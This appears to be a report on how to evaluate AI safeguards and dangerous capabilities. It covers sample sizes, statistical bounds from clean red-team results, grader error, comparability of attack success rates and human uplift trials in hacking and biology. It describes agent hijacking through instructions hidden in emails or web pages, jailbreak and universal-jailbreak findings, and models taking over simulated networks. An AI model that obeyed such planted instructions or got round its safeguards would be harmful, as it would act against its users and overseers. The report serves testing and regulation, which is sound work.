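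The main weakness is that developers name the attacker without describing its resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers' safety policies on this point, among others. One policy, which promises to extrapolate from the testers' resources to those of the actors in its threat models, scored 75%, losing marks because it did not specify the actors' resources. A regulator could specify them in one line of guidance, such as "a group of five with $50,000, three months and one experienced hacker", so that developers couldn't choose a weaker attacker.

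**Testers should add a safety margin to allow for improvements they could not try.** After release, users will find better prompts and harnesses, and falling prices will let them buy more tokens for the same money. METR used a forward-looking version of this margin in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the trend in time horizons aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would pose low risk. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own assurances about elicitation, and it could not rule out a break in the trend.

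Testers can underestimate a trend if they measure it with small token budgets. AISI found that, for models of the past year, time horizons in hacking grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A margin based on the slower trend would run out sooner than expected.

Heron's developer adds a margin of 15 points. That would have covered the 6-point effect of the harness on GPT-5.5 in Starace's study, but not the 28-point effect on Opus 4.7 or the 37-point gap between Astra's best scores in its two harnesses. A fixed margin large enough to cover all these cases would make nearly every model fail. A margin works best after a serious attempt at elicitation, with a good harness and a large token budget, when little uncertainty remains. Regulators could make the margin depend on the testers' effort, adding 15 points if they tried several harnesses, trained the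 model and ran it until *g* fell below 1, and 40 if they ran it once in a basic harness. Heron's score with the margin added would be 70% either way, but a developer confident that its model is weaker than that would have a reason to pay for the better test.

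## How many attempts are enough, and what a success rate shows

A safety margin allows for methods the testers never tried, but not for luck, which affects every score because testers can make only so many attempts. Suppose Heron's developer repairs the filter, testers send Heron 300 new requests for forbidden help, and Heron refuses them all. This result supports a much narrower claim than that the safeguards work.

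### What 300 refusals prove

Although a single forbidden answer would have shown that the safeguards can fail, no number of refusals can rule out failure, because the next request might succeed. The 300 refusals only put a probable upper limit on how often requests like these succeed.

To find the limit, assume that every request has the same chance *p* of success and that no request affects another. The chance that *n* requests all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

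*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 300 requests the bound is 0.99%. If Heron's true failure rate were higher than that, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 refusals in a row. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test doesn't rule out a rate of about 1%. At 1%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once.

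| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 10% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

To show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need to make about 58 attempts, all unsuccessful, for every attempt the attacker can make. For criminals with time for only 200 attempts, that means nearly 12,000 test attempts.

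Public test sets are too small to rule out rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, without a failure 59% of the time. To keep the chance of missing a harm below 5%, testers need 299 prompts if it appears once in 100 prompts and almost 300,000 if it appears once in 100,000. Kaur thinks testers should stop enlarging benchmarks for the rarest harms, state that clean results can't certify a model against them, and say what other evidence they rely on.

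Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether. If an official wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, no failures in 520 prompts would multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14, which is substantial. Kaur adds that at this rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is not very surprising, because one failure in 520 would also favour the lower rate. Testers would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%.

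The formula also requires 300 separate pieces of evidence. Testers often write 30 requests and then reword each one ten times, and if Heron refuses one wording it will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 requests are worth about 158, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%. (Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers methods that model the grouping directly.)

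Finally, the bound covers only requests like those the testers sent. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 queries from real users and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most users aren't attackers, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Nobody can easily check whether they are, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks.

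### Attackers who learn from failure

An upper bound calculated from 300 prewritten requests assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That assumption fits a fixed list, but people learn from refusals, so the bound doesn't apply to them. If Heron refuses a request that mentions a hospital, the petty criminals will leave the hospital out of the next one. After ten refusals they know something about what the filter reacts to, and their eleventh attempt has a better chance than their first. If they post a working method online, other people can succeed on their first attempt.

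An experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST published in January 2025, shows how large the difference can be. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The researchers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, to attack an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time.

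The researchers and colleagues from AISI then built new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks from one simulated workplace and tested them on other tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't built for. The model is long out of date, but the design is still worth copying, because success on the set-aside tasks shows that the attacks worked beyond the examples used to develop them.

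The same researchers tried each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, 25 attempts would practically always have been enough. Some attacks must therefore have had so small a chance that even 25 tries seldom worked. A formula that assumes independent attempts can overestimate the gain from repeating a hopeless attack and underestimate the gain from adapting a promising one.

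An average also doesn't show which tasks succeed. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The data theft had a low success rate, while running a malicious program, which can enable many other attacks, had a high one. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, because an official who saw only the 57% average could not tell whether the agent was vulnerable to a nuisance or to a serious crime.

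Kaur proposes addressing the independence problem by counting campaigns instead of requests. An expert who sends a hundred requests, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different person who starts from scratch. This leaves far fewer trials, but each can be more informative if testers know how good the red team is. They can find out by having the team test a positive control, a model they know has the weakness.

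Suppose a red team breaks 90% of the weak models it gets and 10% of the acceptable ones. Its failure to break Heron is then nine times as likely if Heron is acceptable as if it is weak. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But if the team breaks 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure to break Heron is only 1.5 times as likely if Heron is acceptable as if it is weak. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, yet almost none report how often their red teams break them.

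This is a better basis for judging a red team than its attack success rate, although both percentages are hard to obtain. A vulnerability that a developer plants in a control model may be easier to find than one nobody knows about. Somebody also has to decide what makes a model acceptable, and then let the red team attack several such models.

### What a public competition found

Competitions can bring in many more attackers than a developer would hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They tried to hijack agents running on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and usually had to keep the user from noticing. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

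Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a rate of 0.5%, a tester who made 300 independent attempts would have had a 22% chance of finding no successful attack and concluding that the model was secure.

The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition closed. Many of these attacks may have been variations on a few ideas, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Even so, the participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks. A red team that plans to test until it finds nothing more might have to continue for a very long time.

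CAISI, NIST's testing unit, helped analyze a competition to hijack AI agents. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, and that attacks developed on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. An evaluator who tests a resistant model with attacks developed on weaker ones can therefore expect a reassuring but rather uninformative result. A shared test set should include attacks that have succeeded against the most resistant models available.

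The rates don't predict how often such attacks would succeed outside the competition. Participants could see the whole conversation their text would go into, and they knew exactly what action the agent had to take. Real attackers would usually have to find this out. But participants could plant only one piece of text per attempt and couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for one-step attacks of this kind.

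The rates also do not rank the models reliably. Participants chose which models to attack, although the organisers hid the names, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect. Most models ran without their private reasoning, while a few, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept it, so comparing 0.5% with 8.5% partly means comparing these two settings.

### What "adequate" can mean

A rule can require testers to search adequately for flaws, but not to prove that a model has none. Regulators can judge the search by whether it covered the threat model, how much effort went into it, and whether the testers decided beforehand when to stop.

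Testers list the routes that the attackers in the threat model could take, and report on each one. If all 300 requests to the repaired Heron were single messages in English, they provide no evidence about jobs split across separate accounts. Dividing the 300 attempts equally among five routes raises the upper bound for each route to 4.9%, compared with 1% when all 300 test a single route. A drafter should therefore set a minimum number of attempts for each route as well as an overall total.

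The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage is. The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in December 2025 that AISI's red team had needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safeguards, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but notes that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. An official concerned about criminals who can spend two weeks on an attack could see that several hours is too little protection.

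But time to a first success depends heavily on luck and skill. One team might find the right approach in a few hours, while another might need a month. If a team finds nothing in 80 hours, that shows only that this team needs more than 80 hours. Reports should give the number of teams, their experience and how long each one worked, so that readers don't mistake one team's good or bad luck for a property of the model.

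The stopping rule matters because testers who can stop whenever they like can nearly always produce a good result. Suppose Heron fails on 1% of requests and testers send them in batches of 100. Each batch then has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A developer allowed to run up to five batches and report only the first clean one has a 90% chance of being able to truthfully announce "no failures in 100 requests". To prevent this, Kaur proposes that developers register their harm categories, sampling plan, detectable failure rates and decision criteria before testing.

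A regulator can set the number of attempts by weighing the harm of releasing an unsafe model against the harm of delaying a safe one. Suppose it considers the first 100 times as bad as the second, and begins with no opinion about whether Heron is safe. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from half that rate, 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%. The factor of 100 is a political judgement and people will disagree about it, but they can argue about it openly, which is difficult when a rule simply demands 1,000 prompts.

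An open-ended search by experts needs a different rule, since nobody can say in advance how many requests they will send. The plan could set the number of teams and weeks, and allow an early stop only if the red team finds something that would block release. It might also add a week whenever a team finds a new kind of failure in its last week. If the developer repairs a failure the red team found, the count has to start again with new attempts.

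### Three of ten and six of ten

A small number of runs can mislead in another way when testers do see successes. The results from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, attracted attention, but each came from only ten runs. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over the network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

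The newer checkpoint completed 6 of 10 runs and the older one 3 of 10, but these samples are too small to show that the newer one is better. The exact 95% interval, which contains the success rates reasonably compatible with a result, runs from 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and from 26% to 88% for 6 of 10. If the two checkpoints had been equally good and had completed nine of the 20 runs between them, chance alone would have produced a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At up to 100 million tokens a run, that would be expensive.

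The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before, which gave AISI further grounds for calling the checkpoint stronger. Three successes are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to show how reliably it can do it, so none of these three results is a safe basis for deciding whether a model falls under a rule that applies above a 50% success rate.

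Testers can learn more from each run by recording how far the model progressed. The earlier Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If testers count only finished runs, a model that fails at step 31 scores the same as one that fails at step 5. The steps aren't independent, though, since one obstacle can keep a model from attempting any of the later steps. In Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, the earlier Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI rightly did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

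Fewer runs are enough when a model always succeeds. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that on Zero Energy, AISI's harder network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The exact intervals start at 74% and 72%, so both models would clear a 50% threshold. AISI left out a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra because an infrastructure fault cut it short. If that run had counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's interval would have started at 62%.

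Leaving a run out of the results is reasonable if it had a fault unrelated to the model. But testers should write down which faults disqualify a run before they see any results. Complex tests nearly always have some small fault, and a developer that wants a low score on hacking could look for faults only in the runs where the model succeeded, then exclude those runs.

### From 40 test networks to all the others

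Those intervals describe what would happen if AISI ran the same model on the same network again. They don't cover other networks, which officials mostly want to know about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this distinction by separating two quantities that evaluators often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider set of similar questions that the test represents.

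Suppose Heron's testers run it five times on each of the 40 practice networks, and it breaks into the same 22 every time and always fails on the other 18. Its benchmark accuracy is 55%, with no visible uncertainty. If the 40 networks are a random sample of a wider set, Heron's generalized accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 38% to 71%. That is the same range as after one run on each network, because these repeat runs add no information about networks outside the test. An analyst who wrongly treated the 200 runs as independent would report too narrow a range, 55% give or take 7 points.

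The two figures call for different calculations, and NIST proposes a statistical model that can help with both. In its simplest form, a model of this kind gives each test item a difficulty *d* and the AI system an ability *a*, and connects them to the chance of success *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

It then estimates how widely difficulty varies from item to item, so the testers can see where their uncertainty comes from. If some networks are always easy for Heron and others always impossible, more money should go into building new networks. If Heron sometimes breaks into a network and sometimes fails on the same one, more runs would help.

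A rule about dangerous capabilities should use generalized accuracy, because criminals will attack real networks rather than the practice ones. But the calculation assumes that the test items resemble the wider set, and testers rarely choose items at random. If Heron's 40 networks all contain outdated software because such networks are easy to build, the interval from 38% to 71% applies only to networks with outdated software, and the hospital's software might be more current. The calculation can't reveal this problem, so the testers have to explain in the report how they chose the practice networks and which real networks these are supposed to represent.

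Generalized accuracy is less useful for safeguard tests because it is an average over all possible requests, and attackers look for the ones that work rather than choosing at random. A filter that blocks 99.9% of possible wordings is still of little use if the remaining 0.1% are easy to find.

### A grader that errs more often than the model

So far, every calculation has assumed that the testers know which attempts succeeded. With thousands of answers to read, they usually leave this to another language model. That grader will flag some harmless answers and miss some harmful ones. If *α* is the true failure rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, then on average

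measured rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Suppose Heron's testers send 10,000 requests and 20 of the answers are forbidden, a rate of 0.2%. The grader correctly flags 18 of them, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980 answers, or about 200. The testers report 218 failures, or 2.2%, eleven times the true rate. If the developer then fixed every real failure, the measured rate would drop only to 2.0%, and the developer might conclude that the fix had barely worked. In Heron's original safeguard test, false flags from such a grader could account for about ten of the 15 failures.

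In practice the testers don't know *f* precisely enough to reverse the formula and subtract the errors. If people check 1,000 harmless answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged 20, the true value of *f* could still be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%, a range several times wider than the 0.2% that the testers hope to measure. When failures are rare, it is better to have people read all 218 flagged answers and discard those wrongly flagged. To find out how many harmful answers the grader misses, the testers can mix answers they know are harmful into the set it grades.

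A program can sometimes grade more reliably. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in Gray Swan's competition, software checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action. In most of these, a language model also scored the agent's final message on matters such as whether it hid the attack. The organisers set the passing mark for that score from experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A rule could require programmed checks wherever an outcome leaves a trace, such as a transferred file, and use language models only to judge content.

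Grading errors do more damage when they differ between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two models both fail half the time and a grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader tends to raise false alarms with one model and miss failures with the other. The paper also cites a real case from an earlier study, in which two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of behaving safely for harmful compliance. Because overall accuracy is not enough to detect such differences, testers should measure a grader's errors separately for each model.

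### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates from different studies often can't be compared, even when each is calculated correctly. The rates have to estimate comparable things. Two-year survival under a new treatment, for example, shouldn't be compared with three-year survival under an old one. The rates also have to be measured accurately, which a poor grader or a poor set of requests can prevent.

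Their main example is an older paper that compared two methods of attacking the same Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers generated one answer per request for the method that scored 31%. For the method that scored 89%, they generated 392 answers per request and counted the request as successful if the best one was harmful. An attack with only a 1% chance per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

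The researchers then sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests in their original wording, without any attack method. They tried each request up to 50 times, with a setting that made the answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, although the graders were not identical. Much of the apparent power of the elaborate methods may have come from repeated attempts.

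Some of those 160 requests were also a problem, because they asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the developers' policies forbids. Of the ten requests on political activities, the researchers thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A model that answered all ten would have looked dangerous, even though most of its answers would not have clearly broken the policy.

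Figures in recent reports are easy to misread in the same ways. In the hijacking competition, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but the other 8.5% are missing refusals, not successful hijackings. In a single report, Irregular gives Astra's average success rate on one set of hacking tests (59%) and the share of another set that it solved at least once (20 of 22, or 91%). Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who compared them directly might think the second set was much easier for Astra.

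The same number of successes can also give different rates, depending on what they are divided by. In the competition, participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions. Kaur found a related ambiguity in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which recorded failures on four of 328 prompts. The testers had generated five answers to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Users would need that number because they receive individual answers.

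To make rates comparable, guidance would have to fix at least four things:

- what counts as success, precisely enough that two experts would usually agree on an answer;
- the set of harmful goals, and how the testers chose it;
- the attacker's conditions, including access to the model, number of tries and feedback after each failure;
- how single attempts add up to a rate, for instance whether one success in 50 tries counts as a full success.

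The testers would then report the grader's errors for each model and each method of attack. Token budgets and harnesses have to match as well. A red team that only looks for examples of bad behaviour doesn't need any of this, and Chouldechova and colleagues don't want every exercise turned into a measurement. A regulator who only needs to know whether a vulnerability exists doesn't need a success rate.

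Testers need large samples even when the match is perfect. Kaur calculates that they need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version of Heron has halved a failure rate of 1%. That is more than ten times as many as they need to show that one version fails less than 1% of the time.

Converting one kind of rate into another afterwards is also hard. Suppose Heron gives a forbidden answer to 3% of requests on the first try, and the developer of Egret reports that 12% of the same requests succeeded at least once in ten tries. If every try had the same chance of success, Egret's rate per try would be about 1.3%, and Egret would be safer than Heron. If instead 12% of the requests worked every time and the rest never did, Egret's rate per try would be 12%, and Egret would be much less safe than Heron. Readers can't tell from the published figures which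 is true, but they could from a log of every attempt, which guidance can require developers to keep.

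## Measuring how much a model helps people do harm

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, testers have to watch people attempt the task both ways. A log of every attempt on Heron would not be enough, because it would leave out the people who might use the model.

Suppose testers give 200 people with no training in hacking two weeks to get into a copy of the hospital's payroll system. Half have only the internet, and the other half also have Heron with its safeguards off. Four people succeed in the first group and 12 in the second, so the uplift is 8 percentage points, or a factor of three. Working alone, Heron broke into 55% of the practice networks, but nobody could have predicted either group's success rate from that figure.

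A model's test score can overstate uplift because people ask poor questions or believe wrong answers, or because they could have done the task without the model. The test may also leave out the hardest part of the job, such as keeping cells alive in a dish. A score can also understate uplift, because a model that can't finish a task alone may still help a person finish it if the person can do the steps the model can't.

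Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives three results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices using language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have scored lower than the latest models partly because they had older ones. They beat the experts by six points, but an official who saw only the models' scores might expect anyone with a chatbot to win by more than 30. Measuring uplift would also require the score of similar novices who had no model.

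The gap between a model's test score and the uplift it gives people should be smallest where the model can do the whole job. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network without human help, so a novice using the same version, with its safeguards off, would have needed little skill. The gap should be larger in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

### How each design choice can tilt the result

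People differ far more than copies of a model do, so an uplift trial assigns them to groups at random to avoid putting most of the skilled people in one group. Testers still have to make six choices, each of which can change the result.

**Recruitment.** Recruits should resemble the people in the threat model, but volunteers with weeks to spare are often students. Students can learn a lot from a search engine, which shrinks the uplift, but they may be better at getting useful answers from a chatbot, which increases it. Paid volunteers probably give up more easily than someone with a grudge would, which lowers success in both groups.

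**The comparison group.** NAAIMES defines uplift relative to a "status quo", such as the internet. That was simpler before search engines began to show answers written by AI. If the comparison group has no AI at all, the uplift measured for Heron includes help that any chatbot could have given, so it looks large. If the group may use rival models, the trial measures only what Heron adds, which could be close to nothing even when all the models are dangerous. An official deciding on one release might want the comparison with rival models, but one tracking the total danger needs the comparison with no AI. Adding a third group to the trial would provide both, but would require 50% more participants.

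Participants who have never used a chatbot for difficult work will get less out of the model, so the test will underestimate uplift. Coaching from the developer's best prompt writer would overestimate it if the threat model is about petty criminals. Testers should train all participants before assigning them to groups with or without the model. If only the group with the model were trained, some of the model's apparent benefit could come from the training.

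Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they pick a harmless stand-in task that needs similar skills. If almost nobody can finish it, or nearly everybody can, the groups with and without the model will get similar results however useful the model is. A task that skips the planning, where a model may help most, will understate uplift, while one that skips the manual work will probably overstate it.

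Suppose a model gives no help and testers compare the groups on ten independent measures. At the usual standard of significance, each measure has a 5% chance of a false positive, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. A developer that wants a reassuring result could instead pick the measure with the smallest difference. Testers prevent both problems by registering one main outcome before they start.

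**Scoring.** A scorer who expects the model to help may pass a doubtful sample from someone who used it, while a scorer who wants the model released may fail the same sample. Hiding from scorers which group each sample came from prevents both biases. But participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may give up or try harder. No scoring procedure can correct for that.

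### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio funded the work and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

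The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The product was a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

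Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician assigned them to groups. The 76 people in the comparison group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together before passing them to staff who didn't know whose they were.

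Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the same comparison was 80% to 63%, a statistically significant difference. But attendance came after the random assignment, so regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in more than their access to AI. This was also one of many comparisons. Because the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, readers could tell that the cell result was secondary even if a press release led with it.

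The researchers changed one standard after the trial ended. They cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure because participants had worked with limited materials. They did so before learning who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a figure to favour either one. Guidance should allow such changes only if testers record the date and the reason, as these researchers did.

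### What the null result supports

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimated that AI access made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. (Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each of the three core tasks would give a factor of nearly three, but the researchers' own estimate for the whole sequence is only 1.3.)

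The trial is good evidence that the AI group did much worse than the trial's designers expected. They had planned for 40% of that group to complete the core tasks, but only four of 77 did, and the exact 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of about 13%. The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

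Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People in the AI group successfully grew cells about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But they gradually lost confidence in the models, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily get from text. A reanalysis of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that this was only part of the problem. It looked at the DNA task, the only one that fewer people finished in the AI group than in the internet group. Before any manual work, participants had to select the right pieces of DNA, which they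 could do entirely on a computer.

Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Many had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 were probably more capable than the rest, but it shows how many successes bad advice may have prevented.

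*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), goes further, warning against relying on inexperience for security at all, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is an expert judgement based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial partly supports it, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the core sequence, even though they had a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would need to obtain.

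The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back, and that they handle badly written questions better. These findings are a good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but they concern the quality of the models' advice rather than what novices achieve with it. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, so a developer that cited the 5.2% in 2026 to show that its new model was safe would be misusing it.

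### Why a trial may need 860 people

Testers can calculate how many people they need before they start. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one requires about 430 people in each group (7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025). The number depends heavily on how often people succeed without help.

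| Success without the model | Success with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 7.5% | about 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for a result close to the last row. They expected 19% of the internet group to succeed, and specialists and experienced forecasters in a separate survey had predicted 12%. The actual figure was 6.6%, which left the trial far too small. They also used a one-sided test, which would cut the 430 to about 340 but could show only that a model helped people, not that it made them do worse.

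A trial with 430 people in each group and the same schedule would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would total $2.7 million, not including equipment. A laboratory with room for 153 people would need six eight-week rounds, which would take most of a year.

Developers release models much faster than researchers can complete laboratory trials. During the eight weeks of laboratory work in 2025, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The results came out the following February. The 30 days of access under Order 14409 would have covered barely half of the laboratory work. AISI was reporting tests of GPT-6 Astra's successor less than three months after Astra's release began. A rule that required a new laboratory trial for every release would either stop releases or produce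 trials too small to detect an effect.

Some of the delay is avoidable. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes emerging remedies that include standardised libraries of tasks. If several trials used the same task, testers would know from earlier trials how many people succeed without help, a figure that the designers of the 2025 trial overestimated almost threefold. They would also save the time spent designing and piloting new tasks, though participants would still take eight weeks to complete the trial.

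### What cheaper tests lose

The cheapest substitute is to test the model without people. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. A developer can run a benchmark like this on every new version, but nobody has to understand the model's answer or carry it out, and there is no comparison group. Smith (2026) notes in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that NIST's draft AI 800-2 describes automated benchmarks as less effective where people are part of the system.

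Testers can also have people write a plan instead of carrying it out. Most public studies of uplift in biology have done this, according to Hong and colleagues. These studies take hours instead of weeks and still compare groups, but a plan that impresses an expert may fail in the lab. Hacking is done on a computer, so testers can let people carry out the attack on a copy of the target, which loses much less realism than having them write a plan.

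Small laboratory pilots test manual work but have too few participants to measure uplift reliably. With five people in each of two groups and true success rates of 5% and 10%, there is a 46% chance that nobody succeeds. Such a pilot can show whether the instructions make sense, but a developer shouldn't report it as evidence that a model gives no uplift.

Counting partial progress gives evaluators more information from each participant, since many more people complete early steps than finish. It is hard, however, to decide how much an early step should count. Someone who stops halfway has made nothing dangerous but might have finished with another two months, which the attackers in a threat model may have.

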